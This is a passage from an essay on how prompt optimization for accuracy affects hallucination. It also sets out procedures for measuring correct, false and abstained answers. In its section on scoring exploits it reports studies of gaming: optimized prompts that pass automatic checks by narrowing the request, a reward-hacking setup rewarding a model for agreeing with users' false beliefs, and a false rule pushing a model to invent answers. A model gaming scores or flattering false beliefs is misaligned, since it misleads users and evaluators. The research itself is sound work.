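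Some added facts are too narrow to help even with the same kind of task. SkillOpt's maths document for DeepSeek included an identity about distances in a regular octahedron and a special case about a right triangle with sides 8, 15 and 17, both apparently taken from training problems. The document raised the score by six points on the problems used to select it, but by only 0.4 points on the test.

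Indirect evidence suggests that optimizers seldom learn much from individual answers. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* reports an experiment in which an optimizer was given deliberately wrong reference answers during training. Test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of three benchmarks, although the experiment could reliably detect only large losses. The paper suggests that optimization mostly supplies format and general advice, such as to reason step by step. If so, most optimized prompts add little knowledge that a model could use to correct false claims.

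### Rules about uncertainty

The addition most likely to affect hallucination directly is an instruction about when to answer. Pandey and colleagues' final algebra prompt has a section headed "Handling False Statements", which they say arose "to prevent hallucinating proofs". It tells the model to test a theorem on small values, such as n = 1, before trying to prove it. If the theorem fails, the model should prove the counterexample and leave the original theorem with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, rather than quietly prove an altered version.

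This rule is sensible and reached the final prompt, but there is little evidence that it reduced hallucination. The researchers' own hand-written prompt has much the same rule under the same heading, so the search may not have discovered it. The initial GEPA prompt also contained the warning "Do not invent names", meaning lemma names. The final prompt omitted this warning and included advice to look names up in the documentation.

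DeepSeek's algebra score rose from 91.7% to 100%. This appears to be a gain of three problems out of 36, since every published score is a multiple of 1/36. The perfect score also suggests that the test contained no false theorems, which the rule was meant to catch, unless the checker gave credit for "sorry". Pandey and colleagues didn't count invented proofs or test the prompt without the rule.

A rule can also discourage answering "unknown", as one did in *Textual Gradients* for logic puzzles about which people are lying. The paper traces that rule to a critic model's mistake on one puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered "unknown" for all three people. The critic, used in place of the reference answers, marked all three as telling the truth, although the status of one was indeterminate. The written feedback then generalized that the puzzles are "designed to have definitive answers".

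That claim became stronger during optimization and remained in the final prompt. An early version advised against concluding "unknown" prematurely. Two rounds later, the prompt stated that the puzzles "ALWAYS" have definitive answers and that the model "MUST" determine the status of each person in the question.

The rule was false, but it helped accuracy because most of the model's "unknown" answers were wrong. When the optimizer received the reference answers directly, it usually wrote milder advice, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". This advice described the puzzles more accurately, but the model still often gave up early and scored lower than it did with the false rule. On a puzzle with no definite answer, a model that obeys the false rule has to make one up. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

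This history also suggests that the problem is less likely when the feedback is correct. In Han and Kim's experiment, which scored the optimizers against reference answers, the key phrases of the initial requirements remained in 61 of 63 checks.

Researchers picked out these two rules as interesting examples. Gong and Wen (2026) studied prompt revisions more systematically in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They took 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 runs and had GPT-4o rate each prompt on 12 features, including how much it acknowledged uncertainty. They then compared accuracy changes between revisions that raised a feature's rating and revisions that didn't, adjusting for differences in the earlier prompt.

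When prompts acknowledged uncertainty more, accuracy was slightly lower on maths (2.5 points), multi-step questions (1.5) and commonsense questions (1.4), and higher on logic (1.8) and sequential tasks (4.3). Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the 60 comparisons in the analysis. Optimizing for accuracy therefore doesn't seem to consistently favour adding or removing such wording. The evidence is weak, though, because revisions usually change several things at once, and Gong and Wen didn't measure factuality.

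### Exploits of the scoring

A search can also find prompts that satisfy the scoring method without doing what the developer wanted. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) calls this prompt hacking. Its optimizer has a language model compare two outputs, then rewrites the prompt that produced the worse one. A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, adds an instruction to change as little as possible. The paper compares both versions with TextGrad on 148 difficult IFEval prompts, optimizing each prompt separately, and uses a judge model to identify which results were hacks.

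| Prompts | Flagged as hacks | Average length relative to the original | Passed every check in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1 | Not compared here |
| TextGrad | 86% | 14.7 | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 4.7 | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 2.2 | 75.7% |

Typical hacks tightened a numerical limit or banned words that the task allowed. The responses then passed the automatic checks more reliably but followed a narrower request than the user had made. The judge also flagged about one in eight of the original, unoptimized prompts, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute rates.

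Most of these hacks have no obvious connection to factual accuracy. A prompt that requires more sentences than the user asked for might lead to more false details, but Singhal and colleagues didn't test this.

Other exploits affect truthfulness directly. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA in three settings with deliberately flawed scores, one of which rewarded a model for agreeing with the false beliefs of certain users. Optimized prompts that often led the model to exploit the flaw usually described the exploit openly. After the researchers had a language model delete those passages, exploitation fell and performance on the intended goal improved, although the flawed score went down.

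Reading an optimized prompt before using it is therefore an easy and worthwhile check, but it won't catch everything. The prompt can leave out a bad habit that the model already has. For example, if a model already guesses at every question, the prompt doesn't need to include "always guess" and can look harmless. In rare cases, prompts also encouraged exploits without describing them. In most runs, the optimizer was explicitly asked to look for exploits, which may have made the descriptions more open than usual. The experiments also used only one model to carry out the prompts.

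### Testing what a sentence does

A sentence in a prompt may have no effect, or one that a reader would not expect. In the experiments on single instructions, models responded very differently to the same sentence. Gong and Wen found that adding harmless-looking phrases such as "make sure to" or "ensure" was associated with a 10-point drop in maths accuracy, though most of the drop came from one dataset.

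An ablation tests whether a sentence in a prompt matters by removing it and testing the prompt again on the same questions. *Textual Gradients* did this with the eight sections of the logic-puzzle prompt, removing each section in turn and then trying each one alone, with five runs per version. The section containing the rule against "unknown" affected accuracy.

But this ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the rule that the puzzles always have answers. The removed section also includes useful techniques, such as assuming that a person is lying and looking for a contradiction, and the rule remains at the end of the prompt. A cleaner test would delete every copy of the rule, keep the techniques and count the false answers on puzzles whose correct answer is "unknown".

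Ablation can also show how much of a long prompt is unnecessary. Biddulph and Carroll split optimized prompts into segments, had a language model repeatedly propose which to remove, and kept the versions with the best combinations of length and score. They could often shorten a prompt substantially without lowering its score, and sometimes the score rose.

A developer who shortens a prompt this way and checks only accuracy could easily delete the instruction to abstain. The ablations by Kulin and colleagues and in *Textual Gradients* measured only task scores, so they can show which parts of a prompt help accuracy but not which parts prevent false answers.

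## How to measure accuracy and hallucination together

Han and Kim's experiment comes closest to testing whether an accuracy optimizer also makes a model more truthful, but it lacks a count of false answers. A developer with a few thousand questions and known answers can get that count by optimizing a prompt for accuracy, running it and the initial prompt on questions the optimizer never used, and labeling every response as correct, false, abstained or unusable.

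### The procedure

1. Freeze the model version, temperature, reasoning effort, output cap and any search tools, so that only the prompt differs.
2. Split the task questions into a development set for the optimizer and a test set that it never sees. Keep all factuality questions out of the search.
3. Write down the labelling rules before looking at any results.
4. Run the optimizer on accuracy at least five times with different random seeds, and keep the winning prompt from every run.
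5. Run the initial prompt and every winner on the test set and the factuality questions. Run the initial prompt a second time to learn how many verdicts change by chance.
6. After each abstention, ask the model for its best guess in a separate turn.
7. Count new and repaired errors question by question.

Keeping a model fixed takes some care when it runs on someone else's servers. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's servers rerouted safety-flagged requests to other Claude models, which wrote about 4% of the output. If an optimized prompt triggers more flags, the comparison is partly between different models. Logging which model wrote each response would reveal this. Reasoning effort matters even more. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 an overall score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort.

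The optimized prompt may contain instructions that make little sense for factual questions, such as putting the final answer in a box. It is still best to test the prompt unchanged, because the optimizer selected it with those instructions and users will get it that way.

The labelling rules have to cover hedged answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count these as expressed uncertainty, because the reader gets a warning, and reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. They surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one agreed that researchers should separate the two, but only four said their own paper had done so. For comparing prompts, it seems safer to count a hedged false answer as false and report the number of hedges separately, because otherwise a prompt could lower the hallucination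 rate just by getting the model to add "maybe".

### Matching the test to the kind of hallucination

| Kind of hallucination | Suitable test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| False claims from memory | SimpleQA Verified, or the public AA-Omniscience questions | Correct, false and abstained, without search tools |
| Answers to unanswerable questions | Questions with a false premise or with the supporting text removed, mixed with answerable ones | Invented answers and needless abstentions |
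| False claims in long answers | FActScore biographies | Supported and unsupported claims in each biography |
| Claims that a source doesn't support | Summaries of a supplied document, or answers based on it | Unsupported claims in each response |

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions, and the current version of Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The AA-Omniscience questions are private, but the company also publishes a smaller set calibrated to give similar results. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. Developers may eventually train models on the public questions, which would inflate scores. This matters less when comparing two prompts on one model, since the inflation would affect both.

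Evaluators should include answerable questions alongside unanswerable ones, to detect a prompt that makes the model decline everything. They should also report results for each of the four kinds of test separately, since a combined average would not show whether faithfulness had improved without any improvement on claims from memory.

### Whether the most accurate models hallucinate least

The late-2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows why one number isn't enough to measure both accuracy and hallucination. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions falsely. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, with false answers to 4% of the questions they didn't answer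 correctly. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is roughly 57%.

Argon's accuracy must be much lower. When the current version of the test came out on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a net score of 48, ahead of Argon. A net score of no more than 48 and a hallucination rate of 4% imply that Argon answered at most about half of the questions correctly and 2% to 4% of them falsely. (Carbon took first place a day later, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).)

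So the most accurate model doesn't hallucinate the least. Fable 5.2 gives roughly 30 more correct answers per 100 questions than Argon, but also about 8 to 10 more false ones. If Argon gets 50 right and 2 wrong, it scores higher than Fable 5.2 only when each false answer loses more than about 2.9 points. Most users would probably prefer Fable 5.2, though perhaps not for medical doses. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, though its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that knows little can evidently still avoid false answers by abstaining often enough.

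From one model version to the next, accuracy and hallucination rate have sometimes improved together and sometimes not. Both improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by four points and the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. These figures imply that false answers fell by at least 44% as a share of all questions, whatever the two models' accuracies were.

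Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% versus 65.4%), but the share of non-correct questions that got a false answer rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, false answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%. This matched the gain in accuracy, so the net score, correct minus false answers, didn't change. Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did. It gained 7 points on the benchmark while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

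These models have different weights, so the results can't show what a prompt does, but they do show a problem with using Artificial Analysis' definition to compare prompts. Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers, 25 false ones and 25 abstentions, for a hallucination rate of 25/50, or 50%. A new prompt turns 15 abstentions into correct answers and changes nothing else. The rate rises to 25/35, or 71%, although the model gives no more false answers than before. The share of all questions answered falsely stays at 25%, which better describes what happened.

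### The forced-guess protocol

When a prompt lowers the hallucination rate, the model may be giving more correct answers or just declining more often. To distinguish these cases, Zong and colleagues first let the model answer or abstain, then require its best guess if it abstains. Every question therefore has a final answer, either the first response or the forced guess.

The share of final answers that are correct measures what the model can recall with a given prompt, whether or not it chose to answer. Two further rates measure how well it chose:

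- Error capture is the share of wrong final answers that the model withheld at first by abstaining.
- Retention of correct answers is the share of correct final answers that the model gave straight away.

The abstention score is their sum minus one:

J = error capture + retention − 1

A model that abstains on a random 30% of questions withholds, on average, 30% of its wrong answers and 30% of its correct ones, so J is 0. J is also 0 at any other rate of random abstention. It is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no correct one, and negative if the model withholds a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones.

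This invented example compares an initial prompt with four possible replacements on 100 questions.

| Prompt | Correct at first | False at first | Abstained | Correct after guesses | Error capture | Retention | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 45 | 15 | 40 | 50 | 70% | 90% | 0.60 |
| Better knowledge | 54 | 12 | 34 | 60 | 70% | 90% | 0.60 |
| More caution | 35 | 5 | 60 | 50 | 90% | 70% | 0.60 |
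| Better choice of when to abstain | 48 | 8 | 44 | 50 | 84% | 96% | 0.80 |
| More guessing | 49 | 46 | 5 | 50 | 8% | 98% | 0.06 |

Under the initial prompt, the model abstains on 40 questions. It then guesses on those 40 and gets 5 right, bringing its total to 50 correct final answers. The other 50 are wrong, and the model had first abstained on 35 of them, so error capture is 35/50, or 70%.

The "better knowledge" and "more caution" prompts both reduce false answers, but only the first raises the number correct after guesses, from 50 to 60. With the cautious prompt, that number stays at 50 and J stays at 0.60, so the prompt has moved the model's threshold for answering without improving its knowledge or its ability to select which answers to withhold. The guessing prompt has higher accuracy than the initial one (49% versus 45%), so an accuracy optimizer would prefer it, even though J falls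 almost to zero.

In Zong and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 mini on PopQA, J was 0.044 for the plain prompt, 0.345 for a prompt that allowed the model to say "I don't know", and 0.444 for the full prompt. With the second prompt, the model withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its correct ones.

J can also change just because the model abstains more or less often, so the fairest comparison between two prompts is at the same coverage. Coverage can be matched by asking for a confidence score with every answer and keeping only as many of the most confident answers as needed. Zong and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini at the full prompt's coverage and got a J of 0.482, slightly better than when the model itself chose which questions to answer.

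The confidence scores must then be computed by the same procedure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and varied the text placed before them. The probability that a model assigned to an answer's words separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of an optimized prompt.

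Forcing a model to guess after it abstains may understate its knowledge, because its guesses may be worse than if it had answered directly. The initial prompt also shouldn't mention the forced guess, since that could encourage abstention. The protocol doesn't work for unanswerable questions, which have no correct guess.

#### Checking whether a better prompt could help

Rewording a question can also show which errors a new prompt could plausibly fix. Kim, Gal and colleagues reword each question without adding hints. If any version gets a correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, because the model can apparently retrieve the fact. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. When they re-evaluated 14 methods for handling hallucinations, those meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

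About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. A developer could run this check on the initial prompt's false answers before paying for an optimizer. If most are confabulations, rewording the instruction probably won't make them correct, so the realistic aim is to get the model to abstain on those questions.

The test sets a low bar for what counts as knowledge, though. For the typical semantic illusion, a Gemma model answered only about five of 30 paraphrases correctly, and a Llama model four. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, particularly on questions with few plausible answers.

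### Comparing two prompts question by question

Two prompts with similar hallucination rates can give false answers to different questions. Han and Kim's method for counting broken requirements also works for false answers. A question counts as a new error if it gets a false answer only under the optimized prompt, and as a repaired error if it gets one only under the initial prompt. The change in the hallucination rate is (b − r)/N, where b is the number of new errors, r is the number of repaired errors, and N is the number of questions.

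If the prompts were equally prone to false answers, each changed question would be as likely to be a new error as a repaired one, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test calculates how surprising the actual split would be. For more than about 25 changes, a good approximation is:

z = (b − r) / √(b + r)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose 2,000 questions produce 150 new errors and 90 repaired ones. The hallucination rate has risen by 3 percentage points, and z is 60/√240, or 3.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points. Treating the two sets of responses as unrelated samples would widen it to 0.3 to 5.7 points.

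The developer should repeat the test for accuracy, counting the correct answers gained and lost. Accuracy and hallucination need separate tests because an abstention can turn into either a correct answer or a hallucination.

#### How many questions are enough

The number of questions needed depends on how often the two prompts disagree. Let d be the share of questions on which one prompt produces a false answer and the other doesn't, and let δ be the smallest change worth detecting. Then approximately:

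N = 7.85 · d / δ²

The 7.85 comes from a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ. For a change of 2 points, δ is 0.02:

| Disagreement (d) | Questions needed to detect 2 points | Smallest change that 1,000 questions can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 980 | 2.0 points |
| 10% | about 1,960 | 2.8 points |
| 20% | about 3,920 | 4.0 points |

SimpleQA Verified is therefore large enough to detect a 2-point change only if the prompts disagree on 5% of questions or fewer. Optimized prompts often change how the model responds overall, so 10% or 20% seems more realistic. A pilot with 200 questions gives a rough estimate of d. Averaging several runs of each prompt also helps, because part of the disagreement is random variation between runs. Halving δ quadruples the number of questions needed, so testing for a half-point change is impractical for most developers.

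#### One prompt or one optimizer

These calculations apply to one pair of prompts. To draw a conclusion about the optimizer, the developer also has to allow for differences between its runs. Suppose five runs change the hallucination rate by −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 points. The average is a 2-point increase, but with five runs the 95% interval is from −0.8 to 4.8. If the prompts from different runs really differ in their effect, adding runs will narrow this interval much more than adding questions.

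### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

A prompt's score on the development set depends on both its quality and the questions sampled. The optimizer keeps the highest-scoring prompt, which is more likely than the others to have benefited from a favorable sample, and that advantage doesn't carry over to new questions.

The size of this selection bias is easy to estimate if K candidates are all equally good and the optimizer scores each on the same m questions:

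expected excess = e · √( d / (2m) )

Here d is the share of questions on which two candidates get different verdicts, and e is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of e is 1.87 for 20 candidates and 2.51 for 100. With 150 questions and 20% disagreement, the best of 20 prompts will appear 4.8 points more accurate than it is, and the best of 100 will appear 6.5 points more accurate. In this example no candidate is better than the others, so the whole apparent gain is due to chance. When some candidates really are better, the bias is usually smaller but doesn't disappear.

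Hallucination also looks rarer on the development set than it is. If the model always answers, each lucky correct answer means one fewer false answer. A developer who measures factuality on the questions used in the prompt search will see accuracy rise and hallucination fall, even if neither changes on new questions.

Testing on new questions removes the bias only if the developer doesn't then use the test scores to choose among prompts. A developer who tests five winning prompts and reports only the best score reintroduces the bias. It is better to report the average of all five, or to choose one on a separate validation set and test it once.

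### Artefacts that can pass for a change in truthfulness

Truncation can badly distort a comparison. In Han and Kim's results, an output cap alone made abstention seem to fall sharply. The developer should count the responses that reach the cap under each prompt. If the counts differ by more than a fraction of a percent, the developer should raise the cap and rerun the test.

Unparseable output needs its own label. Counting it as false exaggerates hallucination, and dropping it can favour a prompt whose output is unparseable on the hardest questions. Kim and Kang dropped unparseable answers but reported that at least 89.8% were parseable in every setting, which lets readers estimate how much the missing answers could matter. If 90% of responses are parseable and 20% of those are false, the true hallucination rate is between 18% and 28%.

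Answer length needs checking too. Suppose the initial prompt produces biographies with 20 claims, 90% of them supported, and the optimized prompt produces biographies with 40 claims, 92% of them supported. The percentage has improved, but the average number of unsupported claims has risen from 2 to 3.2. The percentage, the number of unsupported claims and the total number of claims are all worth reporting. Comparing biographies of similar length also helps, although this leaves out any without a match.

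#### Errors by the judge

Short answers are fairly easy to grade, but long answers and summaries usually require a judge model, whose prompt developers can also optimize. *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms* (Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) tested this on HaluBench, a dataset of documents and answers in which people had marked each answer as hallucinated or not. GPT-4o had to decide whether each answer was faithful to its document. It agreed with the human labels 80.9% of the time with the researchers' own prompt, and 85.9% of the time on the 375 test answers with a prompt optimized by MIPROv2.

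The gain may be slightly inflated, because MIPROv2 scored best of six optimizer configurations on the same test answers. The gain is only about 19 answers. No whole number out of 375 gives the starting score of 80.91%, but 301 out of 372 does, so the score may leave out a few unreadable verdicts.

GPT-4o only got better at recognizing hallucinations. HaluBench's answers were already written, so the number of hallucinations in them didn't change. A developer can use a better detector to filter a model's answers or to score prompts in a search. Either might reduce hallucination, but it would take another experiment to find out.

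A better judge can change the measured hallucination rate when the answers haven't changed. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, GPT-4o mini looked for hallucinations in computer scripts, and optimizing its prompt for exact match raised its accuracy from 64% to 82%. Based on the published precision and recall, it flagged about 86% of the scripts before optimization and 63% after, while about half actually contained hallucinations. If someone switched from the original judge to the optimized one while comparing two answering prompts, the measured hallucination rate on a set like this would fall by about 23 points even if the answers were identical. The optimized judge also missed some real hallucinations, as its recall fell from 100% to 94.6%.

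Using the same judge throughout solves this only if its errors are equally common under both prompts. If f is the true share of hallucinated responses, s is the share of those that the judge catches, and q is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = f · s + (1 − f) · q

Take a true rate of 30%, with s at 90% and q at 10%. The measured rate is 34%. Now suppose the optimized prompt leads the model to write more polished answers, and the judge catches only 80% of the hallucinated ones. The measured rate falls to 31%, although the model hallucinates just as often. To rule this out, people should label a random sample of responses from each prompt, perhaps 200, without knowing which prompt produced them. The developer can then estimate s and q for each prompt and correct the measured rates:

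f = (measured rate − q) / (s − q)

The correction adds uncertainty because s and q are also estimates. GPT-4o was still wrong about 14% of the time as a judge after optimization. At that error rate, a 2-point difference between prompts means very little without such a check.

### A reporting table

The table below gives invented results for the 2,000 questions with 150 new errors and 90 repaired ones. Truncated responses contained no answer. Both scores are points per 100 questions, with 1 point added for each correct answer and the stated penalty subtracted for each false one. A real report would have one such table for each kind of factuality test and one for the task itself.

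| Measure | Initial prompt | Optimized prompt | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.0% | 45.0% | +5.0 | 3.4 to 6.6 |
| Hallucination rate | 25.0% | 28.0% | +3.0 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Coverage | 65.0% | 73.0% | +8.0 | 6.5 to 9.5 |
| False-answer rate | 38.5% | 38.4% | −0.1 | −2.0 to 1.8 |
| Truncation rate | 1.0% | 2.0% | +1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Score, false answers lose 1 point | 15.0 | 17.0 | +2.0 | −0.7 to 4.7 |
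| Score, false answers lose 3 points | −35.0 | −39.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 to 1.5 |

With the optimized prompt, the model answers more questions and about the same share of its answers are false, so users see more correct answers and more false ones. Accuracy alone would miss the increase in false answers, as would the share of answers that are false. The optimized prompt scores higher than the original if a false answer loses 1 point and lower if it loses 3, but the intervals for both differences include zero. The two prompts score the same at a penalty of 5/3, or about 1.7 points. If developers publish the percentages of correct and false answers, readers can calculate the score for whatever penalty suits their needs.
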